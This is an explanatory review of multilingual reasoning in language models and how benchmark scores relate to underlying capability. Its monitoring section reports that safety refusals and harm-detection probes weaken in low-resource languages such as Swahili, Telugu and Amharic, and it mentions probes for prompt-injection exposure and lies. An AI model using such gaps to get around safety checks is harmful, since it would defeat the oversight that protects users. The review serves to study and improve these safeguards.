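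The researchers controlled the language of the model's working by writing its first word or phrase, such as "Okay" for English or まず for Japanese, and the model usually continued in that language. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, machine-translated into seven languages. The table gives accuracy with English working, then with working in the question's language.

| Question language | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
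|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 78.8% → 73.6% | 88.4% → 89.8% | 92.4% → 90.6% | 91.4% → 89.4% |
| Spanish | 80.2% → 46.8% | 88.6% → 66.4% | 92.2% → 93.2% | 91.0% → 83.8% |
| Russian | 78.4% → 59.4% | 86.6% → 86.4% | 91.2% → 90.6% | 90.6% → 90.0% |
| Korean | 69.8% → 41.6% | 84.4% → 83.8% | 90.6% → 88.2% | 89.8% → 88.0% |
| Japanese | 74.6% → 32.6% | 85.2% → 63.6% | 90.2% → 87.4% | 89.4% → 81.8% |
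| Telugu | 42.2% → 16.8% | 66.2% → 34.4% | 84.4% → 65.2% | 87.0% → 68.4% |
| Swahili | 37.0% → 3.8% | 52.4% → 14.6% | 67.8% → 55.6% | 72.4% → 29.6% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B seems almost equally good at Korean and Telugu problems when it works in English, scoring 89.8% and 87.0%. Without English, its score falls by less than two points in Korean and almost 19 in Telugu. Only its Telugu performance depends heavily on working in English, which the similar scores didn't show.

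The test resembles an ablation. The model reads the same Telugu question both times, so differences in comprehension cannot explain the loss. When the models reasoned in English, their average accuracy was 87.7% on Chinese questions and 57.4% on Swahili ones. That gap comes from reading the question, including any translation errors. Reasoning in Swahili lowered accuracy on the Swahili questions further, to 25.9%. The loss was smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, where Swahili accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.3%.

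The size of these losses depends partly on how researchers force the change. Without forcing, QwQ-32B had begun with the chosen Swahili phrase on only two problems, so the forced opening put it in an unusual situation. Tam and colleagues also restricted R1-Distill-Llama-8B to tokens used for Japanese. It then solved 42.0% of the Japanese problems, compared with 32.6% when they supplied the opening word. Both figures are far below the 74.6% it reached when reasoning in English.

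The content of the reasoning also changed with the language it began in. Given the same problems in English, R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote an average of 7.3 steps checking its work when it began in English, 8.5 when it began in Chinese and 0.3 when it began in Spanish. These counts are approximate because another language model classified the steps, but the large drop in Spanish suggests that the model skipped part of its usual procedure. Tam and colleagues suggest that each language activates a culturally specific way of solving problems. A simpler explanation is that the model saw few long, self-correcting solutions in Spanish during training.

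None of this shows which internal components differ. The model might use the same attention heads and MLP blocks, but less reliably, when it works through a problem in Telugu.

### Removing what identifies the language

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, intervened on the activations instead. At each layer, they averaged the last-token vectors for each of 11 languages and found the directions along which these averages differed most. They then removed the part of each vector h that lay along those directions:

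new h = h − λM(Mᵀh)

The columns of M are the directions, which are perpendicular unit vectors, and λ sets how much to remove. Eleven averages can differ along at most ten directions, while the vectors in a model such as Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 coordinates, so most of the vector is unchanged.

The researchers did this in the middle layers of ten models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and restored the language information in later layers. Average accuracy rose in every model, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points on MGSM, 1.0 to 5.9 on the commonsense reasoning test XWinograd, and 0.5 to 4.0 on a multilingual version of MMLU.

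Results for individual languages were less consistent. On MGSM, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 16.8% to 20.0% in Swahili but fell from 67.6% to 64.4% in Bengali. Some of these changes may be noise, since the unmodified Qwen2.5-3B scored 59.6% in Japanese in one comparison and 56.0% in another.

When Zhao and colleagues removed language information in their main MGSM experiment, the models improved, while the share of responses in the language of the question stayed about the same or rose slightly. So the models don't seem to have improved simply by switching to English, as Tam and colleagues' results might lead one to suspect. They did write more English when Zhao and colleagues removed more of the language information, or removed it from the upper layers. Strengthening the language information lowered accuracy, most steeply in QwQ-32B. The models therefore seem able to reason without some of the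 information that identifies the language, and that information may even interfere with their reasoning.

This is consistent with a shared reasoning mechanism but does not rule out separate ones. A procedure used only for Chinese might not lie along the ten or fewer directions that distinguish the languages' averages, so the intervention could leave it intact. Accuracy also rose in English, from 79.2% to 84.8% on MGSM in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so part of the benefit may not come from bringing other languages closer to English. Removing random directions would be a useful control, especially since strengthening random features raised Vietnamese accuracy in Song and colleagues' experiment.

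Adding language information can also help. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) studied prompts that give worked examples in English and then ask a question in another language. Shifting the activations of the English examples towards the other language improved performance across three datasets. This result may be compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result, because both interventions bring English and the other language closer together. Theirs moved the other languages towards English, while this one moved English towards the language of the question.

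### Questions that did not start in English

Translated tests make languages easier to compare, but they test only what the original English questions covered. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) instead uses tests built from Amharic, Arabic and Japanese proverbs. A language model wrote short modern scenarios in each language, and the model under test chose which of four proverbs fitted each scenario. In one Japanese item, a mathematics teacher carefully checks exam papers for errors before handing them out, and the correct proverb is about tapping a stone bridge before crossing it.

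Among 14 open models, Gemma 3 27B scored best in Amharic (41.3%) and Arabic (70.1%), and Aya Expanse 32B scored best in Japanese (93.0%). Guessing would give 25%. On an existing English proverb test, Gemma scored 83.0% and Aya 77.5%. A model can therefore score well in English, or on questions translated from English, and still have a poor grasp of material familiar to speakers of another language.

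These results show what translated tests can miss, but they are not evidence of different mechanisms, because Haj Ahmed and Grissom examined only the models' answers. A model that used a single mechanism for all the languages would also fail on a proverb it had never learned. In Amharic, the models' wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the three wrong options, including one chosen to be less plausible, which suggests that the models often did not understand the text.

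The three tests also contain different proverbs and may not be equally hard. The Japanese test has 100 questions, compared with 716 in Amharic and 1,222 in Arabic. Nine of the 14 models scored higher in Japanese than in English, although Haj Ahmed and Grissom describe a consistent gap between English and the other languages. Measuring how much of the difference between languages is hidden by translation would also require a translated test of the same skill in each language.

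### Training in one language

Developers often train a model on English examples and hope that other languages will benefit. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. After training on 1,000 English problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 54.2% on MATH-500 in 11 languages. Adding Russian translations of the same problems raised the average to 57.9%, while doubling the number of English problems instead raised it to only 55.8%.

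Their averages imply that accuracy in English fell slightly, from 79.2% to 78.4%, so all of the gain from the Russian copies of the problems came in other languages. If English training had fully improved a mechanism that every language used equally well, the Russian copies should have added little. The reward also depended on the language of the response, but fewer than 1% of responses were in the wrong language even after English-only training, so correcting the language explains little of the gain.

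Transfer also depends on the training method. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning transferred reasoning gains across ten languages better than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. Supervised fine-tuning often worsened performance in other languages. In a smaller comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics in 11 languages. Its average MGSM score rose from 55.8% to 60.3% with reinforcement learning and fell to 49.1% with supervised fine-tuning on machine-translated solutions. A failure to transfer may therefore come from the training method rather than from separate mechanisms. Similarly, an edit to a stored fact can fail to transfer even if the languages share that fact.

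*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) reports that changes to a model's political opinions carried over from English to other languages. This result is also ambiguous, because English may dominate the other languages inside the model, or training in any of the languages might affect them all. The paper suggests repeating the training in another language to find out.

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, often carries over poorly to languages with little training text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a research review, reports that several studies say the main cause is a lack of text in these languages during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested three models in 23 languages for *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026).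 The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the languages with the most web text and 43.9% in those with the least.

Better training can narrow this gap. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models on four languages and tested them on ten. It reports that safety also improved in the untrained languages. Under earlier methods, Swahili and Javanese had lagged behind other languages. At least some of what a model learns about safety can therefore transfer between languages, though improved behaviour alone does not show that the model uses the same components for each language.

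### Monitoring a model in another language

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it didn't detect the harm, or because detecting it didn't lead to a refusal. Aziz and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by taking the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts in ten well-represented languages. They then used this difference as a direction along which to score prompts in the other languages. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including many where the models often failed to refuse.

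Scores were lower in languages with little text, so a threshold set on English could miss harmful prompts even when they ranked above harmless ones. Resetting the threshold with one or two examples of each kind often helped. Adjusting the activations based on a classifier's output, using 32 examples of each kind, widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. This supports Aziz and colleagues' view that many of the failures occur after the model has detected the harm.

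Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless prompts were too easy to distinguish from the harmful ones. They trained a probe on English and tested it in nine other languages. With ordinary harmless instructions, the AUC in Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. With harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing a computer process, the AUC stayed at 0.99 in French but fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.56 in Amharic. On the easy test, a probe that detected only alarming words could score as well as one that detected harm.

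Tokenisation may explain part of the drop, since Telugu needed about eight tokens per English word. But Hindi still had an AUC of 0.93, even though it needed slightly more tokens than Amharic. Translation errors may also contribute, because a small mistake can erase the difference between two similar prompts. Balani and Panda found that Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation quality but very different drops. However, their measure compares strings of characters, so it could miss a change in one crucial word.

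Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report even weaker transfer for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using translations that native speakers had corrected. If r is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless English prompts, and s is the same difference in another language, they calculate:

retained signal = (r·s) / (r·r)

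This was below 10% for most combinations of model and language. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

A language can have a low retained signal and a high AUC. Retained signal measures how far apart the two averages are, while AUC also depends on how much individual prompts vary. If the averages are a tenth as far apart as in English but the prompts also vary a tenth as much, the AUC is unchanged. This difference in variation cannot explain the negative values that Oppong and colleagues found for some languages, where harmful prompts fall below harmless ones on average. The two studies also used different prompts and layers, and either difference could account for the disagreement. Oppong and colleagues did not alter the activations, so their evidence is correlational.

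Probes for other properties have transferred better. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B to detect when an AI agent had read material containing hidden malicious instructions. An English probe had an AUC of 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese, and a Chinese probe had 0.976 in Chinese and 0.953 in English. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on English lies had a perfect AUC in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. That test covered only statements about capital cities in one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Balani and Panda's results are a reason to test more difficult contrasts before relying on this finding.

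A probe can also fail to transfer even when the information it needs is present. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of false answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The detectors that read the model's internal activity worked well when their training data included the test language, even where the model answered far fewer questions correctly. When trained only on English, they worked poorly in the other languages. These detectors read the final layer, where processing tends to be specific to the output language, so a probe on a middle layer might transfer better.

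*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) compares probes with steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For each of 17 languages, Rahbar trained a probe on XGLM-1.7B to distinguish correct from incorrect subject–verb agreement. Probes transferred less well between typologically more distant languages (correlation −0.66). But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than chance even in their own languages, and excluding those four languages weakened the correlation to −0.47. The failed probes may therefore account for part of the apparent effect of distance. However, excluding them also narrowed the range of distances, which alone could weaken the correlation.

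Steering with another language's direction made the model favour the correct sentence more than steering with a random direction. The extra gain averaged 2.85 natural-log units, which multiplies the odds of the correct sentence by about 17. A language's own direction gave 6.21 units. Directions from all 17 languages, including the four whose probes had failed, beat random directions on average when applied to the other languages. Rahbar found no clear effect of distance between languages on steering, whereas Boguraev and colleagues found weaker causal transfer at greater distances.

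## What can a benchmark score show about capability?

Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems in a mathematics test in English and 90% in Telugu. Its developer might conclude that it is equally good at mathematics in both languages, or that it has one mathematical skill that it uses in both. The scores alone do not establish either conclusion:

1. A benchmark score summarises a model's behaviour on a sample of inputs, under one set of conditions.
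2. More than one mechanism could produce that behaviour.
3. Those mechanisms could behave differently on inputs outside the sample, or after someone changes the model.
4. The score therefore does not settle which wider capability the model has.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several explanations without singling one out.

The first statement describes how benchmarks work. The next two are matters of logic if they claim only that other mechanisms are possible. For any finite test, a programmer could write a program that stores the answers and outputs nonsense for every other input. It would get a perfect score without any wider skill. The conclusion follows, but it is equally true of every exam, so it does not show that a particular score is misleading. Showing that would require evidence that the model might really contain one of several mechanisms,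 and that these mechanisms differ on inputs or changes that matter to someone.

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* describes how BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as assuming that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with the premise. A model with this shortcut would infer "The judge thanked the lawyer" from "The lawyer thanked the judge". When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell. Among multilingual models, Qwen3-30B-A3B had similar scores in Korean and Telugu, but the scores diverged when researchers made it reason in the language of the question.

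Adding similar questions to a benchmark can reveal rare failures on the kinds of problems it already contains, but not failures on kinds it leaves out. If a model fails on one in a hundred problems of the kind a test contains, a random sample of 250 would miss this weakness about 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08), and a much larger sample would almost certainly reveal it.

Even a test of every possible input would not show how a model responds to changes in its internal workings. The two adding machines described at the start agree on all 10,000 of their sums. Suppose a fault stops the machine that uses the school method from carrying from the ones column to the tens. It would then get 4,500 sums wrong, including 36 + 59, for which it would give 85. The other machine has no carrying step, so this fault cannot occur in it. A developer who asks whether a correction made in English will hold in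 Telugu is asking about this kind of difference.

### What more behaviour can show

A score leaves out much of the behaviour that produced it. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 Telugu problems, but one fails mainly on problems with unusual vocabulary and the other on problems with many steps. They have the same score but seem to lack different abilities. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) infers abilities statistically from a system's pattern of successes and failures and the demands of each task. It shows that systems with similar overall performance can have very different levels of those abilities.

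The text a model produces on the way to an answer also contains information about its capability. Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models answer nearly everything correctly, the score no longer separates them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts from such benchmarks still contain signs of capability spread throughout. In some domains, these signs appeared in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages.

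Individual failures are less informative. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail an item because of an unlucky output, ambiguous wording or a script that misreads the answer. It therefore treats a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar items. For two languages, this would mean comparing, say, performance on all the multi-step problems in English and in Telugu. A difference confined to that group is a better clue to the underlying mechanism than the total score or a single wrong answer, though more than one mechanism could still explain it.

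### Functions, algorithms and lookup tables

The idea that different mechanisms can do the same job has a long history in the philosophy of mind. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam used it to argue against the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. His main example, quoted in the course notes *Putnam on identity theory*, is that the theory fails if even one psychological term applies to both a mammal and an octopus but corresponds to a different physical state in each. This is the argument from multiple realizability. Putnam proposed instead that a state such as pain is a functional state of the whole organism. By similar reasoning, a model could count as able to add in both English and Telugu even if it uses a different mechanism in each.

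Two distinctions from cognitive science make this more precise. David Marr separated the function a system computes from the algorithm it follows and from the physical device that runs the algorithm. Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same basic operations. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) explain both distinctions in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* and think Pylyshyn's stronger standard is too demanding for comparing brains with computers. This standard is easier to apply to two languages in one model, because the model has the same basic operations available for both and the open question is whether it uses the same algorithm.

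Equal benchmark scores do not establish even weak equivalence, which requires matching outputs on every input. Richardson and colleagues illustrate this with Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. However, the match breaks when slight changes in wording alter what a task means to people. Centaur also often still fits people's choices when the instructions are missing or misleading, so it seems to reach those choices in a different way than people do.

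Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, mention Centaur more favourably, because a match across many experiments is harder to attribute to chance. But they agree that a good fit does not identify the mechanism. A model can fit the data well overall and still fail on the few conditions that distinguish one theory from another. They recommend comparing models that differ in one respect to find out what the match depends on. Harrasse and colleagues did something similar for languages when they trained one of their models without English.

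Even identical outputs on every possible input might not show that two systems have the same capability. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes an imaginary machine that could pass the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Programmers first list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the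 processing that produces it.

The list would be impossibly long. Block roughly estimates 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences per conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

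A lookup table is practical for a benchmark. A model could get full marks on MGSM in all 11 languages by storing 250 numbers and recognising the questions, because each question has the same answer in every language. Harding and Sharadin cite a study that found GPT-4 had largely memorised a public set of cause-and-effect problems. Unlike Block's machine, a model that has memorised a benchmark will fail on new questions, so developers can detect memorisation by testing its behaviour.

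Block thinks some differences in mechanism don't matter. He imagines Martians who behave like people but have very different minds, and compares that difference to the one between two designs for a machine that makes inferences from English sentences. One design applies its rules to the English sentences directly. The other first translates them into an artificial language, which adds a step but allows simpler rules. He writes that using such a difference to deny that the Martians are intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism".

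A model might answer Telugu questions by translating through English. The translation step can fail, but if it rarely does, relying on it is not evidence that the model is less capable in Telugu. Because of degeneracy, equal scores in two languages do not prove that the model uses the same mechanism for both, and it may be equally capable in both even if the mechanisms differ.

### Interpretability as evaluation

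Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that research on mechanisms could do things that benchmarks cannot. It could find the cause of a known failure, detect faulty reasoning behind a plausible answer, and predict failures before anyone observes them. This would require its claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose also that all the doctors in its training text are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could be responding to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it responds to men, the neuron is not evidence of bias. Both explanations fit the training text perfectly, and only new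 inputs, such as a sentence about a woman doctor, can show which is correct.

The evidence can therefore also fit more than one interpretation of a model, as it did for the small network with many valid circuits. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this. They judge four common families of methods by whether they are reproducible, falsifiable and predictive, and find that none meets all three standards. They rate probes as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable or predictive, sparse autoencoders as not reproducible, and attention maps, which show where a model's attention heads attend, as meeting none of the standards. The fourth family is models built to predict through concepts that experts have labelled. The ratings do not separately cover activation patching or distributed alignment search, which provided some of the best evidence of shared grammar.

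The strongest reason to look inside a model is that inspecting the data can also mislead. Some tests of whether one sentence follows from another allow a model to guess the answer from only one of the two sentences. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that models trained on such data do not necessarily use this shortcut. To find out whether a model does, researchers have to study the model itself, either by changing its inputs or by examining its internal processing.

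Two different mechanisms can both be sound, although Lee and colleagues introduce their argument by contrasting a model that reasons soundly with one that relies on brittle rules of thumb. Researchers who find that a model uses different neurons for arithmetic in English and Hindi have learned something about the model, but to evaluate it they would also need to predict which problems one set of neurons will get wrong, then confirm the prediction. De Varda and colleagues came close to this when they found that the influence of a model's digit circuit on a problem written in words helped predict whether the model would solve it.

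### Severe tests of behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) are more sceptical. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, a draft from May 2026, they consider internal methods "too fragile" to show whether language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. They discuss mental states, not benchmark performance, but many of their reasons apply to both.

In one example, researchers trained a probe on affirmative sentences. It seemed to detect whether a model represented a sentence as true, but it failed on negated sentences. Even a probe that worked on both might not detect belief. A lawyer can accept a client's story for a trial without believing it, and the difference appears only when the setting or the stakes change. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false cannot easily distinguish acceptance from belief.

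Friedman and Duede also argue that observing behaviour helps researchers decide which mechanisms to look for. In early work on weakly electric fish, scientists applied electrical signals to the whole animal. After observing how the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, researchers who trace a model's mechanism only on easy translated problems might miss processing the model needs for harder questions in Telugu.

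Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to combine mechanistic tools with severe tests of behaviour. A test of a hypothesis is severe if a system would almost certainly fail it if the hypothesis were false. Checking whether a model scores equally in English and Telugu is not a severe test of a shared skill, because two separate skills could easily produce equal scores. Suppose a model with a shared skill would pass some test 95% of the time. If a model with separate skills would pass 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the skill is shared by only about 1.06 (0.95 / 0.90). If a model with separate skills would pass only 5% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by 19 (0.95 / 0.05).

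A stricter test might be to train the model in English on an invented mathematical operation, then ask it to perform the same operation in Telugu. The operation would need a different name in each language, with the Telugu name introduced separately, so that the model could not succeed by recognising a familiar name. Success would be good evidence that the two languages share some mechanism, but failure would be harder to interpret because transfer also depends on the training method.

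Friedman and Duede accept that what a model does in one context may not hold in another, and they see this limit of behavioural testing as a reason for caution and gradual progress. But developers sometimes have to make decisions about conditions they cannot test in advance, and a well-tested account of the mechanism could help. The two positions overlap, since Lee and colleagues also want interpretations to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The two groups differ mainly in how much they expect internal methods to contribute.

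### Capability as reliable success

A third approach begins with what a model can reliably do. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a simple definition of this kind. If m(q, p) measures success on question q with prompt p, the model has the capability when:

average of m(q, p) ≥ τ

The average covers a range of questions and prompts. Performance must be significantly above the baseline τ and remain so when the wording changes slightly. The definition does not mention mechanisms.

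Harding and Sharadin add a condition because a model can succeed by coincidence. If a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the answer 57 is correct but is no evidence that the model can add. On their account, a model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. Background conditions include the style of prompt and the method for choosing each token.

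They also propose a behavioural test for whether an output is directed at a task. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change does not matter. A model that is adding should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, but the same answer if "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that was told to output 57 fails the first check. An evaluator would discard outputs that fail the test, then measure how often the remaining ones are correct.

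Harding and Sharadin come close to the view that a mechanism is irrelevant unless it affects reliability, since they accept that someone whose rule of thumb works in every case has the ability. But their definition depends on the best explanation of the output, and they acknowledge that behaviour may not show which explanation is best. Researchers may then have to examine and alter the model's internal representations. Harding and Sharadin also allow for tests of capability that require a model to represent certain information or perform a certain kind of computation.

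On their account, Qwen3-30B-A3B can solve Telugu problems if its accuracy when reasoning in English is reliable enough, because one favourable set of conditions is sufficient. The model did much better on these problems when it reasoned in English. Solving them while reasoning in Telugu is a separate capability. A teacher who wants to show the reasoning to Telugu-speaking pupils needs the model to have both.

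The definition also depends on where people will use the model. If a model will only ever receive one language, Harding and Sharadin would not test it by translating its inputs. A model can therefore have a capability in English even if the mechanism behind it fails in Telugu.

However, reliability describes the model as it is now. Two models could be equally reliable in English and Telugu on every test, yet a correction made in English might carry over to Telugu in only one of them. A developer who plans to keep changing a model therefore has a reason to study its mechanisms, even if they don't affect its present capabilities. The alternative is to test each change in every language.

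### Matching claims to evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes a pilot study of the gap between the strength of interpretability papers' claims and the strength of their methods. The table below applies the same comparison to claims about a model that performs equally well in two languages.

A claim need not depend on the one before it. A developer can confirm that a correction carries over without knowing whether the languages share a mechanism. And, as with edited facts, a shared mechanism does not guarantee that the correction will carry over.

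| Claim about the model | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| It answers these items correctly in both languages | Results for each item, with checked translations and scoring | Equal average scores |
| It can solve other problems of this kind in both languages | New problems, with different numbers and wording, that it cannot have memorised | A high score on a public benchmark |
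| It will cope with unfamiliar kinds of problem in both languages | Tests on those kinds of problem, or an account of the mechanism that has already predicted behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | More questions of the original kind |
| It has one skill common to both languages | Swaps of intermediate values between languages that change the answer as predicted, and losses in both languages when researchers disable the same parts, with unrelated abilities intact | Equal scores, similar activations or overlapping circuits |
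| It uses a different mechanism in each language | A part or step that one language needs and the other does not, with repeated searches in each language and items matched for difficulty and word frequency | Little overlap between two circuits |
| Its mechanism in one language is worse | Conditions in which that mechanism is less reliable | A difference between the mechanisms |
| A correction in one language will hold in the other | The correction itself, tested in the other language with several phrasings and with related and unrelated questions | A shared mechanism, or the success of a different correction |
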